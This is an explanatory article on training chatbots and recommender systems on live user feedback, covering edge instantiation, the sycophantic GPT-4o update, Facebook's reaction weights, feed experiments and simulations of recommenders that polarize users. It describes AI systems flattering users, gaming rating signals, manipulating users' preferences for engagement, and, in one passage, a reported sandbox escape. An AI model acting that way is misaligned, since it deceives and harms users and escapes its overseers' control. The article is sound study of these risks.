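# Training AI models on live user feedback as optimization of real-world outcomes

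## What it means to train on live feedback, and why edge instantiation comes up

Training on live user feedback means adjusting an AI system after its release, using the behaviour of its real users as the measure of success. A video service does this when it retrains its recommendations on yesterday's clicks, and a chatbot company does it when it trains on users' thumbs-up ratings. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly finished training on prepared data before releasing a model to the public, but this is changing. In late 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff to boost ChatGPT and asked for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a newspaper account of his memo.

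Training on live feedback interests people who study AI safety because a system that learns from its users also experiments on them. It raises an older concern too, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, named edge instantiation. This is the tendency of a strong optimizer to pick an extreme solution that satisfies the stated goal but not the intended one. Developers who train a model in a closed test environment have practical reasons to set this concern aside, but several of those reasons no longer apply once the model is interacting with users.

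### A chatbot rated by thumbs

Suppose a company puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer its chatbot gives, and a user asks the chatbot what it thinks of a weak business plan. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible replies: a candid one, which the model gives 95% of the time, and a flattering one, which it gives 5% of the time. These probabilities are a small part of the model's policy, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines as a function from each situation to a probability for each possible action. Training a model means changing these probabilities.

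Training adjusts the model to raise a number called the reward signal, which here could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Suppose 50% of users who get a candid reply press thumbs-up, compared with 80% of those who get a flattering one. Average reward then rises as flattering replies become more common.

The company wants helpful answers and uses thumbs as a measurable proxy for them. According to Lambert, chatbots are trained on human preferences because there is no universally good reward function for them. Researchers call what the developer actually wants the "gold" reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the gold reward as a quantity that is never observed, and restates an earlier empirical finding that it rises for a while and then falls as training pushes the proxy up.

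The company also has to decide which model version's ratings to train on. Ratings of last month's version describe replies that this month's version may no longer give. On-policy data avoids this mismatch because the rated replies come from the version being trained. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, tries to keep its data on-policy or nearly so. One reason, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by its engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is that stale data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

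Many developers restrain the process with a KL penalty, which they subtract from the reward and which grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually the version they started with. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The flattering reply to the business plan rises from 5% to only 7% when β is 1, but to 51% when β is 0.1.

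A KL penalty limits how far a model drifts from its starting point, but it doesn't improve the proxy. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where a second model stood in for the gold reward, the penalty raised the proxy score a run could reach at a given amount of drift but brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

### Offline training and the feedback loop

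Offline training follows a fixed sequence of steps and ends when the model is released. Lambert summarises the recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developer first trains a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model answers about 31,000 prepared prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the developer tests the model and releases it.

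(The word "offline" has a narrower sense in reinforcement learning. Course slides from Stanford (2026) reserve it for learning from an existing dataset with no new data from the policy in training, and by that standard InstructGPT's last stage was online. The broader sense, training on fixed data or in test environments that ends before the model meets users, is the one that matters for the contrast with live feedback.)

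Training on live feedback is a repeating cycle. The developer releases a version of the model, records what users do with it, converts those records into a reward signal, updates the weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour), runs some checks and releases the result. The new version's users then generate the next batch of data. At Cursor, one cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

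Developers have a real motive to train on live feedback. Jackson and colleagues point out that a company can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully in a test environment but has much more trouble imitating the programmer. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft Research paper, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that a model trained offline is released as a "static artifact" and that its developer discards everything it encounters afterwards. They built a training loop that needs no numerical reward. The model plays a game, writes down lessons from the text the environment returns, and is then trained to behave without those notes as it would with them. Over successive rounds, small models got better at two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and one of them cut its answers to roughly 70% of their original length. These results are decent evidence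 that this kind of loop can improve a model, but they reveal little about loops that involve people, because losing a game of Sokoban harms no one.

Lambert notes that in the standard offline method, one prompt and one answer make a complete episode, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. A live user, however, writes the next message in response to the last answer. The owner of the weak business plan may borrow money because of a flattering answer and come back a week later with a different question.

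### Two optimizers in the loop

A feedback loop can have two ways of pushing a model towards whatever scores well on users' signals, and only one is training in the usual sense.

The familiar way to train a model on feedback is to update its weights. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the system gives the model a prompt, rates the responses by a weighted mix of reward signals, and changes the model's weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that mix.

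The other route is the developer's choice among finished versions. Before a full release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small group of users gets a candidate model, and it compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of people on the current version. In April 2025 the test favoured the candidate, and OpenAI released the model even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The model was markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

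Choosing which version of a model to release also puts optimization pressure on it, even when no user data is used in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to evolution. If changes to a model were random mutations, and a company kept only those that raised the number of returning users, the company would be selecting for changes that bring users back. The essay also compares A/B testing to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, in which a good trial changes the model and a bad one leaves it alone. It estimates that this selection is weak, at about one bit of information per proposed update, but updates are frequent (it counts 92 changes to the coding tool Claude Code in October 2025 alone). The essay assumes that companies mostly watch retention, which is a guess about business incentives. OpenAI's own list of A/B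 metrics includes thumbs ratings and preferences as well as usage.

Selection also acts on all of a version's changes together. If a new version has a better memory feature and a slightly more ingratiating tone, and users like it overall, the tone stays whether or not anyone proposed it.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Edge instantiation*, an article for Arbital, a wiki that explained mathematics and AI alignment, that the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. Maximizing a score that seems to reward an ordinary, desirable outcome may therefore produce a bizarre outcome that scores higher. His example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AIs to make people smile, using pictures of smiling faces as the teaching material. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would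 fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because making each one as small as possible allows the greatest number of them.

Edge instantiation involves more than ambiguous instructions. Following an ambiguous order at random would usually produce something fairly normal, but maximization systematically favors abnormal results. Yudkowsky takes his explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when a search maximizes some features of a solution, it tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, a search for the most human safety possible would reduce human freedom to zero.

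The business plan shows the same drift in miniature. Add a third reply, in which the chatbot begs the user for a good rating. The starting model would produce it once in a million times, and let us suppose that every user who saw it would press thumbs-up. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these probabilities as the penalty weakens:

| Reply | Starting model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
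|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 95% | 49% | 4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Flattering | 5% | 51% | 95% | 69% | 0.01% |
| Begging | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 31% | 99.99% |

Mild optimization makes the model somewhat more flattering, which a developer might notice and even tolerate, but strong optimization produces a reply that no one at the company had thought of.

Asking for less than the maximum does not obviously help. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that must fill a cauldron and gets full marks if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water. An AI that maximizes its chance of full marks can still raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep filling the cauldron in case something removes the water.

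The argument's most important premise is that human values are complex. If a short formula captured everything people care about, a developer could write it down, and the extreme solution would be the best one. Yudkowsky also assumes that a capable optimizer does not pursue what people meant unless someone has built it to.

Arbital's companion article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what can happen when programmers respond to an AI's bad solutions by forbidding them. In its example, an AI with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers add computing power, and its best plan becomes giving people heroin. They subtract 100 points for that, and the best plan becomes cocaine. They ban every drug on the official schedules, and it tries to invent a new one. They ban forcing drugs on people, and it builds a separate machine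 to do so, then hires humans, then runs an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin willingly. After one more ban, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. It notices that it could alter human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates only after it has become so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it.

When people dislike X, the best attainable solution to a goal U, they can add a penalty P that excludes it. Once the AI has more options to search, the new best solution is X′, the plan most like X that does not trigger P, because plans close to X mostly share whatever made it score highly. Arbital's article lists three conditions under which this should recur: something searches for whatever meets a criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a bad solution, and no one can state the value at stake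 exactly. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can check every square. Chess has far too many positions for that, but it fails the third because a program can recognise a win with certainty. Neither is possible for human welfare. For example, the set of poisonous molecules has an enormously complicated boundary, which a handful of labelled examples will not trace.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment beneath the article that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something minus a list of ad hoc exceptions, because the design "looks totally doomed". He read the article more as a case against that design than as a forecast. Yudkowsky answered that they probably disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich space of options, and he expected that they would. Training on user feedback doesn't fit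 neatly into either position. A company that trains on thumbs ratings, finds its model flattering people, adds a signal against flattery and resumes training has gone through one cycle of the happiness story on a far smaller scale, although no company plans to "maximize thumbs-up, minus flattery".

### What offline training offered, and what live feedback takes away

An engineer could accept all of this and still disregard it for a model trained offline, for four reasons. The search is limited, because training adjusts a model that already writes like a person and doesn't explore all possible plans. The trials happen in a sandbox, where a terrible answer goes only to a grading program. The developer can undo the effects of a bad trial by resetting the sandbox. And people check the finished model before release, so a bizarre solution would have to escape their notice.

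Training on live feedback cannot be sandboxed, because each trial is a conversation with a customer. Sandboxes can fail in offline training too. In late July 2026, ThePrint reported, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another platform, Hugging Face. But an escape is a failure of offline training, whereas a live feedback loop gets its data through contact with the outside world. That contact also limits what a reset can undo. A company can restore old weights within a day or so, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but it cannot return users to the state they were in before they acted on the model's advice.

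Models trained on live feedback are still checked before release, but less thoroughly. OpenAI says its routine includes experts spending significant time with each candidate model. A five-hour cycle leaves no time for that. Jackson and colleagues describe a check made up of automated test suites, and the new version goes live if no significant regression appears. A/B tests have a different weakness, because they measure the same user reactions as the reward signal. Approval of one version also doesn't carry over to the next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of risks from AI systems that act on their own, warns that an update can remove safety behaviour that used to work while leaving the system at least as competent. Yudkowsky would add that checks on a weak system reassure too easily, because extreme solutions come within reach only as the system becomes more capable.

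The last factor is the limited search, and the effect of live feedback on it is hard to predict. Lambert reports in his lecture that reinforcement learning on on-policy data tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, and several 2026 training recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty. Live training that stays on-policy should therefore keep the model somewhat close to its starting point within each round, but not necessarily across rounds. If every round starts from the last release, a model can take hundreds of short steps in one direction. Live use also samples far more widely. A reply that the model gives once in a million times would probably never turn up among InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts, but a popular chatbot would produce it regularly. One thumbs-up on such a reply would barely change the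 weights, but it would make the reply slightly more common in the next round. How far this compounds depends on how strongly training optimizes for user feedback.

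## Recommender systems trained on clicks, watch time and reactions

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees. Companies trained these systems on live user behaviour for years before they had chatbots to train. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter have done this for long enough that outsiders have been able to test some of the effects on users.

### How YouTube's recommender learns from its own logs

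*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a recommender that Google was running on YouTube. It was one of many programs that proposed videos for the home page or the panel beside a video. A separate model scored and ordered the proposals before anyone saw them.

Like the chatbot in the business-plan example, the recommender has a policy, but it chooses among millions of videos instead of two replies. A neural network reads the user's past activity in order and condenses it into a list of numbers representing the user's current interests. Every video has a list of numbers too, and the better the two lists match, the higher the probability the policy gives that video. The reward is based on user behaviour such as clicks and watch time. A video that the user ignores gets a reward of zero, while the reward for a video that the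 user clicks on also includes activity over the next four to ten hours.

The training method, REINFORCE, goes through the log one recommendation at a time and adjusts the network to make the recommended video more likely in that situation. A bigger reward produces a bigger adjustment. Recommending video a to a user in state s adds R · ∇log π(a|s) to the update, where R is the reward that followed and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives the video. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the network's weights that increases this probability.

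This method assumes on-policy data, which YouTube doesn't have. Google collects the logs every few hours and updates the network many times before releasing a new version. Some of the logged recommendations also come from the site's other recommenders, which follow very different policies. Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of users unworkable, so Google has to show a video to real people to find out how they react.

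A recommender trained on another system's logs can learn to recommend the wrong items. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points each. The old recommender favours the low-value videos, showing the worst 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. Without correction for this bias, the new recommender learns to show each video with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best video (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10) each get about 5% of recommendations, and the two middle videos get almost 14% each.

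If the company kept retraining on each new version's logs, this bias would fade, because every round multiplies a video's share by its reward. After ten rounds, the best video would have 46% of recommendations. Real platforms constantly add new videos, so they never run ten rounds on the same catalogue. But the same arithmetic applies to anything with a small, lasting advantage in the reward signal, including a video that has this advantage because it upsets people.

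To correct the bias, Chen and colleagues multiply each record by an importance weight, π/β, which is the probability that the new policy would choose the video divided by the probability that the old systems would. If the old systems showed a video once in 55 times and the new policy would show it once in five, a click on it counts 11 times. Google could not simply record β, partly because many recommenders feed the log, so they train a second output of the network to predict what the old systems would have shown. In simulation, the policy trained with this weight finds the best video however skewed the logs are.

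The weights can become very large when β is tiny, so YouTube caps them at about 20. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy can overfit to a few logged recommendations that happened to earn a high reward. Adding a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, similar to the one in chatbot training, brought no further improvement. They argue that keeping each new policy close to the last one doesn't suit recommendation, because catalogues and tastes change too quickly. A recommender of this kind can therefore change more in one update than a chatbot trained with a KL penalty.

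YouTube also has to fill a whole page, but training with the importance weight alone puts nearly all the probability on the single best video. The "top-K" correction in the paper's title multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the system draws and π is the policy's probability of choosing the video. For a video the policy rarely chooses, the multiplier is close to K, which makes the updates larger. As the video becomes likely to appear on the page, the multiplier falls towards zero and training barely changes the video's probability. In a simulation with one video worth 10 points, another worth 9 and eight worth 1, the corrected policy splits its recommendations roughly 60 to 40 between the top two, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The correction is meant to collect more reward from each page, but it also limits how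 extreme the policy can become.

Google tested each change on YouTube's users in A/B tests lasting several days:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling some recommendations at random from the policy, and training on the results | +0.07% | not reported |
| Importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The survey points out that these gains can't be added into a total, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test. They are still real gains on a site with billions of users. It is less clear whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were "getting more enjoyment", but the next change raised watch time and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed. Their paper reports no test in which users were asked for their opinion.

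*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying importance weights across several consecutive recommendations, so that training can improve a whole visit. Its recommender learns only from logs that other policies produced. With a longer horizon, training credits recommendations for more of what users do later, including the effects of any change in taste that the recommender caused. Researchers have studied such changes in simulations.

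### Facebook's points for likes, comments and anger

At Facebook, employees chose by hand how much each kind of user reaction was worth. In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. The company quickly planned a new metric that December, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report on internal documents. Facebook introduced the metric, "meaningful social interactions", in January 2018, according to Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked documents.

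The software calculates a single score for every post that could appear in a user's feed and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Much of the score comes from predictions of how the user will respond, each multiplied by a point value. Flow's *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the 2018 values, in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected.

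Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of reacting with an emoji and a 0.1% chance of writing a significant comment. Leaving the multipliers aside, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.28. A provocative political post might have only a 4% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reaction and a 1% chance of a significant comment. It scores 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.49 and ranks above the photo, although the user is much less likely to respond to it at all.

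Facebook's staff worried early on about what this would reward. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation of the documents, quote an employee's warning that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That April an employee described collecting evidence that political figures were weaponizing anger reactions, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. Managers turned down proposals to lower the weight of anger more than once before they acted. These are the values that Merrill and Oremus found, measured in likes:

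| Period | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Other weights also caused problems. Live videos could get up to 600 times the normal weight, which helped some low-quality ones spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. A comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until the company closed that loophole. People who wanted a large audience could learn which posts did well and write more like them, so the ranking formula affected what people wrote as well as what they read.

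The company did have a penalty for harmful posts, which could halve a post's score. A typical post scored a few hundred, so halving pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached as much as a billion, so that even half the score kept them at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. The penalty worked on ordinary posts but failed on the most extreme ones, which is a small, practical case of the problem Yudkowsky describes. However, an engineer could fix this version easily by capping the score.

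Some commentators thought the Post's story was misleading. Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it far more often, about 11 billion times a week against 429 million. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* also criticised the framing. They have a point about the totals, since at five points each, angry reactions would supply under 2% of the points from likes, loves and angry reactions combined. But the totals don't show which posts ranked higher because of the extra points, and the internal research found that angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts.

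Facebook's own data on dropping the anger weight are better evidence. When the company set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their level of activity did not change, so at least by that measure the weight had not benefited Facebook.

Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the system, saying the company had tested several versions before launch and kept updating the formula in response to research and user feedback. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company was working to reduce the reach of posts that attract a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that with any optimization "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

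### What users say they want

Clicks and comments are proxies for what users value, and researchers can check them by asking people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about the tweets in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

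The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents by 0.17 SD.

Participants wanted to see the tweets ranked by engagement slightly more than the newest ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but among political tweets they preferred the newest, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the evidence that engagement conflicts with stated preference comes from the political tweets.

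Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the tweets that each participant said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that trained on stated preferences could end up with calmer but more one-sided feeds. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from all its posts might do better.

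The study measured one moment in each user's feed. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Effects on political attitudes

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt just after reading a tweet. Experiments that looked for lasting changes in attitudes have produced mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

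This result is strong evidence about the effects of turning ranking off, but it does not establish how ranking had already affected people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning ranking on as well as off on X (formerly Twitter). They paid active US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. X had no part in running it.

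Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current news more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one.

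Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The ranked feed showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts after switching back. If that is right, restoring the chronological feed does not undo the ranked feed's effect on the user. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey did not capture. The conservative tilt is also hard to attribute to engagement alone, since a platform's owner can shape its ranking for other reasons.

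Some researchers have changed what the ranking favours instead of removing it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. *Science* published the results in 2025. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it either moved those posts down the feed or added more of them.

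People who saw fewer hostile political posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Neither change measurably affected how much people used X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This weakens the simple explanation that ranking promotes hostility because hostility gets the most clicks.

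*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the X experiments, also covered Facebook and Reddit. It changed the feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election, comparing the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, or adding news from reliable sources. Overall, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The effect is small, but the study reached people only on desktop computers. It also could not measure the effect of writers adapting to the new ranking.

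Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, no outside team could have increased it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation, in which a chronological feed raised engagement on X in about a third of the months studied. Platforms clearly optimize for engagement, but these results suggest they are still some way from the maximum.

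People who used the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The feed with added news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but had one of the worst scores for user experience, at −0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people and that the new posts may have pushed out ones that users valued. A developer who optimized for some measure of social benefit instead of engagement would still have to decide how much user dissatisfaction to accept.

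These studies disagree in large part because they tested different changes. Removing ranking after years of use has little effect on people's politics, introducing it can shift some opinions, and filtering posts for hostility slightly changes how people feel about their opponents. None of the experiments could show what happens when a whole country uses the same ranking and politicians write their posts to suit it. There is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking serves users imperfectly, but the evidence on whether it has made societies more polarized is much weaker.

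### How platforms rank now, and the Los Angeles verdict

Stray and colleagues report that platforms still rank posts largely by predicted views, clicks, watch time and similar behaviour. A practical reason, according to Milli and colleagues, is that users rarely fill in surveys or press buttons such as "do not recommend", while everyone who opens an app produces engagement data. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Chatbot companies have similar data, and some have begun to tune their models for engagement.

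In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's social media addiction and awarded $6 million in damages, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict concerned one person and the products' overall design, so it does not show how much of the harm came from ranking. Meta appealed in July 2026, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

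## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users

The experiments on X and Facebook compared feeds that engineers had already designed. They did not test whether a recommender trained on engagement could learn to change its users because changed users click more. Outside researchers cannot retrain a live platform's recommender, so most work on this question uses simulated users.

### Two ways to get more clicks

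A recommender rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by serving users better, for instance by learning that someone prefers jazz to pop. It can also do so by shifting users' tastes towards content they will click on more reliably.

Suppose a recommender has two kinds of video, music and angry political commentary, and shows a user ten videos in a row. At the start, the user clicks on music 50% of the time and on commentary 30% of the time. Each time the user sees one kind of video, the chance of a click on that kind rises by 10 percentage points, up to a ceiling. Music is already at its ceiling of 50%, but commentary can reach 90%. These are the expected clicks:

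| Video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always music | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Always commentary | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

A short-sighted system, which picks the video most likely to get the next click, shows music every time. A far-sighted system, which maximizes clicks over all ten videos, shows only commentary. Commentary's running total of clicks is lower than music's for the first four videos, equal at the fifth and higher from the sixth on. What the user sees therefore depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

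A system that optimizes only for the next click can reach the same result by accident. If it shows commentary three times at random, perhaps to test the user's reaction, the chance of a click rises to 60%. Commentary is then the best choice for the next click too, so the system keeps showing it.

### How a change of training method can expose the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away and keeping others. The shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions in its own data. It is a problem when the developer wants better predictions and the system instead scores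 higher by making people more predictable.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. In the example above, commentary scores higher over ten videos whichever system is running, but the short-sighted system cannot learn this. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. A developer may unknowingly rely on it staying hidden, and then expose it by changing the training method.

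To test this, they had an agent play repeated rounds of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. They trained agents on the current round's reward alone, which favours defecting, and almost all of them learned to defect. Then they added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the software regularly overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still rewarded defecting, but the copying step favoured cooperators, because an agent that always cooperates earns 0 points a round and one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now to change one's future situation, as the far-sighted recommender does with commentary.

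Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, exposed the incentive without any copying. It settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions to make this possible. Because the agent mostly repeated its last move, it usually cooperated right after cooperating, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Population-based training resembles a company choosing among finished versions of a model. A platform might train its recommender only on the next click but keep whichever version has the best monthly figures. That choice would then favor versions that slowly change users in ways that improve those figures, even though next-click training does not measure such changes.

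Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always raised their interest in that type of article, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders that went through population-based training became accurate sooner. They also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience. At the same accuracy, population-based training shifted users more than ordinary training did only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, it shifted them less. If this pattern holds elsewhere, tests on a weak recommender will not show how a stronger one behaves.

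Users drifted under every recommender in this simulation because the researchers had built the drift in. The experiment shows that a training method can speed up and increase drift, but it provides no evidence that real readers drift this way.

### Simulated users who become more partisan

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating users' opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. Their formal test compares the system with a hypothetical copy that went through the same training in a world where recommendations never affect preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system exploits user tampering.

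Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on some research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan. Each right-wing article therefore tends to raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to 75%. The recommender has only counts of the articles it has shown from each source and the clicks they received, with no information about anyone's opinions.

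A Q-learning agent learned a three-stage strategy for partisan users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. By then they had become much keener on left-wing articles, and the agent switched to showing mostly those. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already liked. The agent also used the strategy on kinds of partisan users that were not in its training.

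A much cruder recommender earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs still converged on the polarizing strategy. A developer who looked only at the clicks would have trouble telling the two systems apart. But the result also suggests that in this simulation a developer could have avoided tampering and lost few clicks.

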